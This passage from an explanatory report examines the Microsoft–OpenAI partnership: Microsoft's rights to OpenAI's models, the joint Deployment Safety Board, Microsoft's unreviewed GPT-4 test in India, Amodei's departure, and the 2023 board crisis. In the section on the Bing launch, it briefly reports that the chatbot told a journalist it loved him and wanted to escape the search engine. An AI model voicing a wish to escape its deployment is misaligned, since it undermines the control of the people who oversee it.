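Musk asked the court to undo much of this. He wanted OpenAI to return to nonprofit status and sought about $150 billion for the nonprofit from OpenAI and Microsoft, DW reported. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the restructuring stood.

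Musk had accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duty to the charity. eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’* reports that the jury rejected this claim too because of the time limit. It therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had done anything wrong. In a pretrial ruling quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Gonzalez Rogers had found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had actual knowledge of wrongdoing, "beyond vague suspicion," but this meant only that the question should go to trial. In the same ruling, she threw out Musk's separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at his expense.

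The best-known piece of that evidence is an email Scott sent in March 2018, after learning of OpenAI's commercial plans. He wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back." At trial he said he had been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue those plans at all, and that the donor he had in mind was Hoffman. He later learned that Hoffman was investing in the for-profit company, which would have answered his question about Hoffman but not about the other donors. When Musk's lawyer asked whether Microsoft had checked that the deal complied with nonprofit law, Scott said he did not know, because other people at Microsoft had handled the legal work.

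## Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models and the power to hold back a release

OpenAI's board could order a delay if a new model seemed unsafe, but that would achieve little if Microsoft already had the model and could release it anyway. Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that when Amodei's group learned how much access Altman had promised Microsoft, they feared the promises would make it far harder, or even impossible, to prevent the deployment of a model that turned out to have safety problems.

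The power to hold back a release was a more immediate problem than mergers or AGI, because OpenAI was constantly training new models and already worried about some of them. In February 2019, five months before the deal, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, saying that people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released smaller versions first and the full model in November. OpenAI could set its own timetable because no outside company had a claim on GPT-2.

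Altman had once wanted a formal rule for such cases. In October 2015, before OpenAI existed, he suggested that he and Musk start a "Safety Board" to act as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to the list of trial exhibits that techyes reproduces. A month later he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He also wanted the researchers' employment contracts to refer to the rule. It is unclear whether OpenAI adopted it. Even if it did, its bylaws could bind only OpenAI and its staff, so OpenAI needed a promise from Microsoft to hold back a model that Microsoft also had.

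### What Microsoft could claim in 2019

Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage of the trial gave the 2019 contract's definition of AGI but not its terms on access. The best public evidence about those terms is still Brockman's statement to Kahn in July 2019 that OpenAI could refuse to license any given technology. If the contract matched that description, OpenAI could have kept an unsafe model from Microsoft without having to prove that it was unsafe.

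That is hard to reconcile with the fears Hao describes. The contract may have treated access and licensing separately, in which case Microsoft's engineers might have had a right to examine or test a model before the companies agreed on a licence to sell it. Altman could also have made promises outside the contract, or Brockman could have described the terms too generously. Amodei's group may also have understood the option but doubted that OpenAI would ever use it against the company paying for its computers. Hao reports what the group feared but does not establish which of these explanations is true.

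The timing of delivery would have mattered as much as the right to refuse. Suppose OpenAI finishes training a model in January and wants to test it for six months. If Microsoft can claim a copy as soon as training ends, it can have a product on sale by spring, while OpenAI is still testing. The delay holds up both companies only if Microsoft has to wait for OpenAI to release the model. It is unclear which rule the 2019 contract contained. By 2022 Microsoft was using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released, so by then it had begun to receive models before their release.

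The permitted uses are also uncertain. OpenAI said in 2019 that Microsoft would help commercialize its technology, which could mean selling OpenAI's models to other businesses, building them into Microsoft's own software, or both. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a comparison of AI partnerships by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, says Microsoft could do both by April 2026. The difference matters for safety because Microsoft can change or withdraw a feature in its own search engine within hours, but if it sells access to thousands of developers, it has to find out what each one has built before it can judge the harm.

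### The exclusive cloud terms

The deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud provider. OpenAI had previously been free to change suppliers, and had done so. In 2016 it was running its research on Amazon's cloud, under an agreement that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to an internal Microsoft presentation that GeekWire describes. That August, Altman complained to Musk that Amazon was being difficult about the terms, especially its marketing demands. He had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing over three years and asked whether Musk minded a switch. Musk replied that "Gifts are only as good as the T&C" and asked to see the exact conditions.

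In 2016 OpenAI could threaten to leave a supplier over something as minor as publicity, but after July 2019 its agreement with Microsoft barred it from taking its work elsewhere, even over a disagreement about safety. Nobody has reported that the cloud terms themselves gave Microsoft a right to use models stored on its servers, and cloud customers normally keep ownership of what they store. But the terms made it riskier for OpenAI to refuse to license a model, because Microsoft could respond by being slow to build the next supercomputer, and OpenAI could not buy the capacity from Google instead.

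Exclusivity also made it harder for OpenAI to keep a new model secret from Microsoft. A company that supplies the processors for a very large training run knows roughly how large the run is and when it ends. Microsoft would therefore probably have known that a new model existed, and could have asked for it, even if OpenAI preferred not to discuss it yet. This is an inference from how cloud computing works, and no witness is known to have described such a request.

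Having a single provider had one possible safety benefit. Fewer companies handled the models, and OpenAI had to persuade only one partner if it wanted a release stopped. That benefit ended when Microsoft lost its exclusive rights in April 2026. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft, but it may have more sellers to convince if it wants to withdraw a model.

### GPT-3 and the licence of September 2020

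GPT-3 was the first important model OpenAI released after the deal. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer it through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to a model over the internet and get its output back without having the model itself. OpenAI could therefore reject applicants, look for misuse and cut off anyone who broke its rules. For a lab that had worried about GPT-2, this was a sensible compromise between keeping a model secret and publishing it.

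In September, Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Musk wrote publicly that this seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Altman contacted him in October to defend the arrangement. He said OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get the money "with the least compromise." According to the exhibits, he also said that Microsoft had received a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, while OpenAI would "retain autonomy to release our work ourselves."

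Altman was answering the complaint that OpenAI had become closed, so he stressed that it could still release its work. Amodei's group instead wanted to know whether OpenAI could stop a release, and Altman's message suggests it had no such power over Microsoft's copy. OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but it could not cut off Microsoft in the same way, because Microsoft could run its copy on its own machines. Only the terms of the licence could have limited Microsoft, and it is unclear whether they included safety conditions.

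OpenAI went on selling access to GPT-3 through its API after granting Microsoft an exclusive licence, though some people took "exclusive" to mean that only Microsoft could now use the model. The licence was probably exclusive in the sense that no other company could get the model itself. This was safer than licensing GPT-3 to several technology companies, each of which would have had its own copy and decided for itself what risks were acceptable.

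Microsoft's separate licence for GPT-3, which came 14 months after the investment, is the best evidence that Brockman had described the 2019 terms accurately. If Microsoft had already had the right to put every new model into its products, it would not have needed another agreement. The second agreement may only have added exclusivity or filled in details that the first had left open, but the simpler reading is that Microsoft bought a favoured position in 2019 and each licence still needed OpenAI's agreement.

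It is a poor test of whether OpenAI could have refused, though, because OpenAI evidently wanted to agree. Later that October, Altman asked Musk for advice about a further investment from Microsoft. OpenAI was unlikely to deny Microsoft its latest model when it was about to ask Microsoft for more money.

Amodei's position on the licence is uncertain. He had led the research behind GPT-3, and his quarrel with Altman over the list of test customers shows that he wanted to oversee the model's release closely, but not that he opposed giving Microsoft a copy. Given what Hao reports about his group's fears, he may well have opposed it. He resigned three months after the licence was announced.

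### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, after Amodei had left, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a procedure for reviewing models together. Microsoft (2023) described it in a reply to the British government, which had asked AI companies for their safety policies before its summit that autumn. When a model crossed a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on, a joint Deployment Safety Board had to review it before its first release, or before either company put it to a further use. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for several advanced models, including GPT-4.

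On paper, this was close to what Amodei's group had lacked. The review covered "downstream deployment," so Microsoft could not argue that a model was fit for Bing or Word just because OpenAI had approved it for its own service. It also began with what a model could do, which catches problems that nobody anticipated when planning the product. Microsoft presented the board as a voluntary step taken well before any government required one.

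It is less clear who sat on the board and how it made decisions. The word "joint" implies members from both companies. If every release needed the agreement of both sides, either company could block the other. If a majority could decide, the company with more members would control the result. If the board could only advise, neither company had to wait for it. Microsoft's description of the thresholds as a trigger for review leaves all three possible, because a company can complete a review and then ignore its findings.

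People at OpenAI seem to have regarded the board's approval as compulsory. In the passage that thezvi quotes, The New Yorker calls the review "required," and the employee who told a director that Microsoft had skipped it used the word "breach," which suggests an obligation. But the word doesn't show whether that obligation was in a contract that OpenAI could enforce or only in an internal procedure that both companies had promised to follow.

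### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India who did not know which model they were talking to. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes The New Yorker's findings. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board.

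OpenAI's directors found out by accident, when an employee took Tasha McCauley, one of the independent directors, aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored." Windows Central, covering a different report on Altman's dismissal, also describes him attending a meeting without telling the directors about the test. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations in that report, which concerned much more than India.

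Accounts differ on what Microsoft released. The New Yorker, as thezvi quotes it, calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, while Madhyamam and Windows Central call it GPT-4. Both probably mean a chatbot built on an unfinished GPT-4. Releasing GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, would have been more serious than releasing a chatbot built on an older model, which would have been a routine product test.

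Microsoft's explanations changed. In February 2023, after the new Bing had alarmed some users, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 and that the feature used earlier models. This may have been true of the tests in 2020 and 2021, when GPT-4 did not exist, but it left out what happened in 2022. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft later denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had. The confirmation is the strongest evidence in the episode, because Microsoft had good reason to maintain its denial if it could.

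Later models learned about "Sydney," the chatbot's internal name, from text on the internet. But most of what people wrote about Sydney followed the public launch in February 2023, and they would have written it even if Microsoft had never run a test in India. thezvi therefore goes too far in arguing that the test had permanent effects because text about Sydney ended up in later models' training data.

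In Microsoft's defence, a limited test on real users is a good way to find problems before a large launch, but it helps only if somebody acts on the results. Users in India did find problems. Fortune (2023) reported that they appear to have used the chatbot months before the journalists who made it famous, and Semafor found that early testers had complained about its behaviour. Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February, and within days it had told Roose, then writing for The New York Times, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that the company's researchers, policy experts and engineers studied the potential harms before the launch. If so, either the complaints from India did not reach them or they thought the problems were tolerable.

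The episode caused little lasting harm, and GPT-4 was not capable of anything catastrophic. But it still bears on the question Amodei's group had raised, because Microsoft deployed a model against OpenAI's advice and without the required approval of a joint board. There is no report that OpenAI demanded the model back, suspended deliveries or went to court.

OpenAI had a strong reason to let the matter go. By October 2022 it was in advanced talks with Microsoft about new funding, according to an article by The Information that became a trial exhibit. Microsoft committed $10 billion in January 2023. OpenAI would have been accusing Microsoft of ignoring a safety process at about the time it needed Microsoft to agree to the funding. This may also be why Altman did not tell his board about the test, although he could have thought it too minor to mention.

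### The launch of Bing

The wider launch of Bing in February 2023 followed a similar pattern. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on its unreleased model, which could give inconsistent answers. Lokmat Times, which carried a news agency's summary of the same report, said OpenAI urged Microsoft to launch more slowly. Microsoft went ahead and gave the public access to GPT-4 about a month before OpenAI released the model under its own name.

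This seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the joint review. Both can be true if the board approved the launch while some people at OpenAI still thought it premature. In that case, the board did its job and the OpenAI staff who objected lost the argument. It would also mean that either OpenAI's representatives agreed to a launch their colleagues opposed, or Microsoft didn't need their agreement. The published accounts don't show which.

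Microsoft could move this quickly because it had the model itself. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, only a few teams inside Microsoft could see the models' code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. This restriction improved safety by protecting the weights against theft and leaks. But a single team with the weights can deploy a model, so the restriction did not help OpenAI hold one back.

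When the chatbot misbehaved, Microsoft limited how long users could talk to it, and the strangest conversations became rarer. Its ability to fix the problem is a point in favour of a partner with its own engineers and its own published standard for responsible AI, and Microsoft had a better reputation in this area than most technology companies. But Microsoft made the decisions both to launch the chatbot and to fix it.

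### Whether OpenAI had a right to refuse

In 2019, OpenAI probably had the right to refuse to license a model to Microsoft. Brockman described this right in writing two days after the announcement, and the separate agreement for GPT-3 supports his account. OpenAI could have used the right for safety or any other reason. It would not have helped once OpenAI had licensed a model and handed over a copy, and no published account describes a right to recall one.

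OpenAI seems to have lost that right later, most likely in the agreements of 2021 or 2023. By 2025 Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless OpenAI declared AGI, which left OpenAI little room to decide on access model by model. The joint review of 2021 may have been meant to replace that discretion with a shared procedure. If the procedure was binding, Microsoft broke it at least once without any known penalty, so in practice OpenAI depended on Microsoft's cooperation.

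The terms of October 2025 did not restore the right. OpenAI announced safety guardrails but did not define them, and they apply only to models built after AGI. The contract might have no guardrails for a dangerous model short of AGI, although the joint review could still apply. Even if OpenAI had kept such a model internal, Microsoft might still have had access to it, because Microsoft's rights to research had not yet ended.

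Anthropic made a different bargain with its own large investor, Amazon. According to a comparison by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, Amazon has no rights to Anthropic's technology comparable to Microsoft's rights at OpenAI. Amazon offers Anthropic's Claude models to its cloud customers as a distributor, and a distributor can sell only what its supplier provides, so Anthropic should find it easier than OpenAI does to withhold a model. Amodei may have learned from 2019, but Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to keep its technology to itself, and by the time it dealt with Amazon in 2023, it was widely known that language models were valuable. The law firm also warns that Anthropic still depends on its partners, because moving the training of a large model to different chips takes a great deal of engineering.

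If Brockman described the 2019 deal correctly, Amodei's group therefore seems to have been wrong about its terms but right about where it would lead. OpenAI could have said no to Microsoft in 2019 and 2020, when its models were too weak to do much damage. By 2022, when OpenAI had a model it wanted to hold back, it could only advise Microsoft.

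## Whether the partnership would have sidelined safety-minded leaders anyway

When Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without completing a required safety review, Amodei had been gone for more than a year. Better terms in 2019 might have kept him there, with more say over such decisions. But the terms may hardly have mattered, because the partnership might have pushed people like him aside whatever the contract said. The argument for this view goes as follows:

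1. Larger models cost more than donors will give, so a lab needs outside investors.
2. Investors who put in that much want products.
3. Products need release dates.
4. People who can delay a release get in the way, so they lose their influence or leave.

OpenAI's own managers could have pushed out safety-minded leaders while trying to keep Microsoft happy. The argument therefore doesn't require Microsoft to have wanted anyone gone, and nobody reports that it did.

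### Capital, products and dates

There is good evidence that OpenAI needed outside money, and that need gives an investor influence beyond what is written in the contract. In Z Finance's translation of The Information's profile, Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on company governance, says that Anthropic's dependence on expensive chips and data centres gives investors enormous power, because the company has to satisfy them to keep raising money. The same was true of OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not order OpenAI to release anything, but OpenAI's managers had to consider what would persuade Microsoft to invest again.

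It is less clear that Microsoft wanted products at first. Its chief financial officer expected the company to make money mainly from Azure, and OpenAI warned all its investors that it might never make a profit. OpenAI nonetheless began selling access to GPT-3 within 11 months of the deal. There is no account of Microsoft asking for this, so the early commercial push probably came at least partly from OpenAI's own executives. The best evidence that an investor wanted revenue is the $100 million target of 2022, which came after Amodei left.

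Release dates matter most when a lab has competitors. If a product would earn $10 million a month, three more months of testing would cost $30 million, which a company that has just raised $1 billion can afford. The delay would cost far more if a rival launched in those three months and kept the customers. OpenAI had few rivals selling anything like GPT-3 in 2020, but Amodei then helped create one, Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by suggesting that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. If so, his departure increased the pressure on the safety researchers who stayed at OpenAI.

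### Amodei's influence after the deal

Amodei became vice president of research in November 2019, four months after Microsoft's investment was announced. According to Hagey and Jin's article in To Vima, he was to report directly to Altman. Altman and Brockman had also reluctantly accepted his demand that Brockman stay out of the language-model work. These facts count against the last step of the argument, at least for 2019, because if it were true, Amodei should have lost influence once Microsoft's money arrived.

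A former colleague quoted by 龙 recalled that Amodei often said OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right. The colleague called "because safety" a shortcut to winning any dispute. People outside the safety teams found this very irritating. According to 量子位, managers came to suspect that Amodei was using safety to take over decisions, while he thought they would drop any safety measure that conflicted with commercial interests.

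Amodei's allies could still block proposals in 2020. Altman met the rapper Kanye West that year and suggested letting him test GPT-3 before its general release. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it too risky to give an unfinished model to someone whose recent behaviour had been so erratic, and he had the idea dropped. But this was an easy case, because OpenAI had little to lose by refusing one celebrity. The longer list of approved GPT-3 customers, which Amodei said Altman had never mentioned, suggests that executives could bypass Amodei when more was at stake.

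Amodei's power also seems to have depended on constant personal effort. Someone who spoke with him at the time told Roose that there was a new crisis every day, and that unless Amodei threw a fit, Altman would do something crazy within 24 hours. This description is plainly partisan, but if Amodei saw his position this way, he had good reason to want a formal power that didn't depend on constant confrontation.

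### What he asked for in 2020

Toward the end of 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei's conditions differ from one account to another:

| Condition | Reported by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| His safety team could stop the release of new products | 量子位 and 龙, both summarizing Roose | OpenAI refused |
| He would report directly to the board | Hagey and Jin, in To Vima | Not stated, but he left |
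| He would not have to work with Brockman | Hagey and Jin, in To Vima | Not stated, but he left |

Amodei may have made all three demands together or at different times. Sutskever gave another version in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman*. He had written in a memo to OpenAI's directors that Amodei wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever testified that he did not know the conditions precisely but thought they were unfair. His information came from Mira Murati, and as chief scientist he would probably have lost authority if Amodei had run all the research.

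Amodei asked for the power to delay products on safety grounds in the months around OpenAI's licensing of GPT-3 to Microsoft, and the company refused. 龙 reports that he expected the refusal and hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise. He and his future co-founders already had a private Slack channel called "BATNA," a negotiators' abbreviation for the best alternative to an agreement. According to 量子位, they used it to discuss which researchers to take with them, where to find money and how many processors they would need. If Amodei expected to lose, the refusal is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have accepted from someone who meant to stay, and it supports the argument from commercial pressure less than it seems to.

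Together, the conditions would have been hard for any chief executive to accept. Amodei would have been able to stop any product, and Altman could not have overruled him without going to the board. Altman would also have had to remove or sideline a co-founder. The head of a nonprofit with no investors would probably have refused them too.

OpenAI also agreed to a similar check soon afterwards, the joint Deployment Safety Board of 2021, so it evidently did not object to every safety review that might delay a product. It may have objected mainly to giving Amodei the final say. But Microsoft later ignored that board in India, and a veto held by Amodei might have been harder to ignore.

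### Quarrels older than the deal

Hagey and Jin attribute the break largely to personal conflict, much of it from before Microsoft invested. The earliest disagreement they describe was in 2016, at the San Francisco house that Amodei shared with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Brockman argued that AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most optimistic forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Brockman later saw this as a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

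Other fights were about status and could have happened without an investor. In 2018 Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei became angry when he learned that Brockman and Altman would show the slides to Barack Obama without him. At a staff meeting, Amodei listed reasons to keep Brockman off the language project. One was that Alec Radford, whose research had laid the groundwork for the GPT models, did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified that Amodei had used his preferences this way.

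A dispute in March 2020 is harder to classify. Altman had asked the executives to review one another, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes and get her way. Altman called the review "tough but fair." She answered it point by point, and the fight grew so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw it. This is the kind of conflict the argument predicts if the processes were safety checks on products, but it was an ordinary power struggle if they were a manager's way of keeping control. Hagey and Jin do not describe the processes, which could have served both purposes.

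Amodei put at least some of the blame on Sam Altman rather than commerce. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," he wrote, as thezvi quotes from The New Yorker. If he was right, neither a better contract with Microsoft nor a different investor would have solved the problem.

### What happened to the people who stayed

The argument is more convincing for the years after OpenAI had a popular product. In 2023 the company announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that the real figure was between 1% and 2%, according to thezvi, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips.

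Leike complained to Murati, by then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Leike left for Anthropic and wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman, 2026).

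Leike's experience fits the argument better than Amodei's does. His team competed for computing power with a product that had a huge number of users, so he could be sidelined without anyone rejecting a formal demand or removing him from his job. The product mattered to Microsoft as well as OpenAI, but the accounts of Leike's complaint contain no claim that Microsoft influenced how the computing power was allocated.

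The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 had far more formal power than Leike or Amodei. They needed nobody's permission, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and Nadella learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did.

By Monday, Nadella had committed to hiring Altman and said anyone else leaving OpenAI was welcome at Microsoft. He said he would continue to work with OpenAI but would push for changes to its governance, since "surprises are bad." More than 700 of about 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, changed sides. Altman returned that week, and most of the directors who had voted against him gave up their seats.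 According to Tech Brew, the board has since filled with his allies.

Microsoft's offer greatly strengthened the employees' threat. People who resign in protest usually risk their income and the work they care about, but these employees could expect jobs alongside the same colleagues, at a company that owned the computers and already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter." Confino thought Microsoft had an even stronger option in withholding computing power. There is no report that Microsoft threatened to do so, and it had no need to because nearly the whole staff was ready to leave.

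The board lost partly for reasons other than commercial pressure. It had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving details, so employees had little reason to take its side. Many also had a financial stake in OpenAI that would have lost value if the company fell apart. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. If the board had prepared its case, it might have kept enough employees to survive.

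A promise by Microsoft not to recruit OpenAI's staff might have helped a great deal. When Amodei's group left in 2020, OpenAI gave them a few weeks to invite colleagues along, and in return they promised not to recruit its staff for the following year. No account of the Microsoft agreements mentions a similar promise. Employees could still have applied to Microsoft on their own, but a ban on recruiting would have made it much harder for Nadella to offer jobs to the whole company over a weekend. Amodei is not known to have asked for such a term in 2019, and few people would have thought of it when Microsoft was investing in a lab of about 100 people.

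### Amodei's own part in the pressure

Amodei helped create the need for capital that he later complained about. He had argued in a 2017 essay that larger models would be smarter, and his team then worked out "scaling laws," formulas that predict how much a model will improve as it grows. The scaling laws made large spending easier to justify, because a lab could estimate the benefit before paying for it. They also implied that costs would rise quickly. If each step of improvement takes ten times as much computing, a lab that starts with a $10 million training run will reach a $10 billion one in three steps.

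His team also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The researchers wanted to steer models away from harmful output, but the method also made models much easier to sell. In her chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), Hao lists both techniques among the safety projects that later brought OpenAI commercial success. Many safety-minded researchers felt that the company had used their work for the opposite of what they intended.

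Amodei had not been trying to keep models small, though the complaint is understandable. Hao describes him as wanting to speed up AI development while slowing its adoption. That would be expensive, because someone has to pay for the largest models in the world while the lab holds back the products that could fund them. A rich donor might pay, or an investor might for a few years. A government might too, but Amodei had already objected to the one plan that involved governments.

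Amodei compares himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and urged colleagues to keep it secret. Szilard then drafted the letter that led to the American bomb project, and later fought to restrain the bomb's use. VandeHei, summarizing Roose's book, says Amodei believes he has to reach powerful AI before more reckless people do. The comparison gives him a reason to build larger models despite the danger, so he would have needed a wealthy backer at any lab where he set the direction.

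In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo about two kinds of AI company. According to Hagey and Jin, he described OpenAI as a "market" company, which expected to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

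The published account does not explain what the percentages measure. If they are shares of spending, the commercial quarter has to fund the rest. A lab with a budget of $1 billion would spend $250 million on its products and need $1 billion of revenue from them, or four dollars for every dollar spent. If it fell short, it would have to ask investors for money, and they would probably want it to move toward the market side. The memo's goal is sensible, but it doesn't remove this commercial pressure. When Amodei founded Anthropic, he imagined a lab of about 50 people and thought AGI would cost around $10 billion. Anthropic now has thousands of employees and sells its models on a vast scale.

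### Whether OpenAI could have won better terms

Anthropic's deals show that an AI lab can raise money from a cloud company without accepting all the terms OpenAI accepted. Besides keeping the rights to its technology, Anthropic has no widely reported agreement to share revenue with Amazon, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. It made Amazon its primary cloud provider in 2023 and later its primary training partner, but doesn't appear to have promised to use only Amazon. It also trains and runs models on chips from Google and Nvidia.

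Google both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. The rights it received for its investment are less clear, so the comparison of licences rests on Amazon. But Google's role as a second supplier may be just as important. If Amazon were unhappy about a delayed model and slow to provide computers, Anthropic could move some of its work to Google, at considerable expense. OpenAI, by contrast, had agreed in 2019 to use only Microsoft's cloud.

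Several Anthropic investors told The Information that they had almost no influence over Amodei. According to Z Finance, one of them invested even though he had noted, as an unusual risk, that he did not believe Amodei really cared about making money. Investors will accept weak rights if they want a stake in a company badly enough.

In 2019, OpenAI had no product and no plan for making money. By the time Anthropic negotiated with Amazon, ChatGPT had shown that people would pay for language models, and cloud companies were competing for the few labs that could make good ones. Anthropic could also learn from OpenAI's experience.

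Altman had said in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, so it could have spent part of 2019 looking for another bidder. But it would have lost ground to Google by delaying, and another cloud company might have asked for the same terms.

OpenAI could probably have won a narrow exception to Microsoft's power over mergers, for a careful rival about to build AGI, if Altman had pressed for it. Microsoft accepted the AGI clause easily because its executives thought AGI was a fantasy, and the situation this exception covered should have seemed almost as unlikely to them. The right to use a second cloud provider would have been much harder to win, because Azure revenue was Microsoft's main financial reason for the deal. Unfortunately for Amodei, that right would also have done more to protect someone who wanted to delay a release.

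### If Amodei had stayed, or Microsoft had not invested

Better terms would have removed one of Amodei's grievances, but they probably would not have kept him at OpenAI. None of his reported conditions in 2020 concerned Microsoft. Two were about Brockman and the chain of command, and the veto was a limit on OpenAI's own managers. He has denied that his group left because of the Microsoft deal. If he had stayed and OpenAI had been free to buy computing elsewhere, he could have argued for a delay without risking the lab's only supplier, and the company could have listened to him more easily. But OpenAI would still have needed billions of dollars from someone, and he would still have distrusted Altman.

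With the 2019 terms unchanged, Amodei would have needed a compromise with Altman to stay, perhaps shared power over releases instead of a personal veto. The later treatment of Leike and Sutskever suggests he would have struggled after ChatGPT. Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a director, and he left in May 2024. Demis Hassabis kept his job after selling DeepMind to Google but, according to VandeHei's summary of Roose, had to join a race he didn't want. Amodei might also have kept a senior title but had little control over OpenAI's pace.

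But Amodei, unlike Leike, led the people who had built GPT-3, and they were willing to follow him out. OpenAI's executives had reportedly dropped the plan to sell AGI to governments after employees talked of quitting. New safety researchers did join OpenAI after 2020, according to Hao, but they had not built its most important model. If Amodei's group had stayed, Altman would have risked losing them each time he overruled them. OpenAI would also not have had to compete with Anthropic, though it would still have had to compete with Google. Amodei would probably have kept real influence until at least 2022. After that, the evidence points toward another confrontation, and it is hard to say who would have won.

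Without Microsoft's investment, OpenAI would have run short of money around the end of 2020 unless it found another backer or trained smaller models. A different cloud company would also have wanted customers for its computers. Anthropic's history shows that a lab can start with safety as its purpose, take money from other companies and still enter a commercial race. Amodei's feud with Brockman and his doubts about Altman had begun before the deal, so he might well have left even without it.

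If OpenAI had relied on several smaller investors, the events of November 2023 would have been less likely to follow the same course. They depended on Microsoft's offer to hire the entire staff, which it could make because it had the money, rights to OpenAI's technology, and the computers to continue the work. Smaller investors would have found it much harder to make that offer, and the directors might have had more than a weekend to explain their decision.
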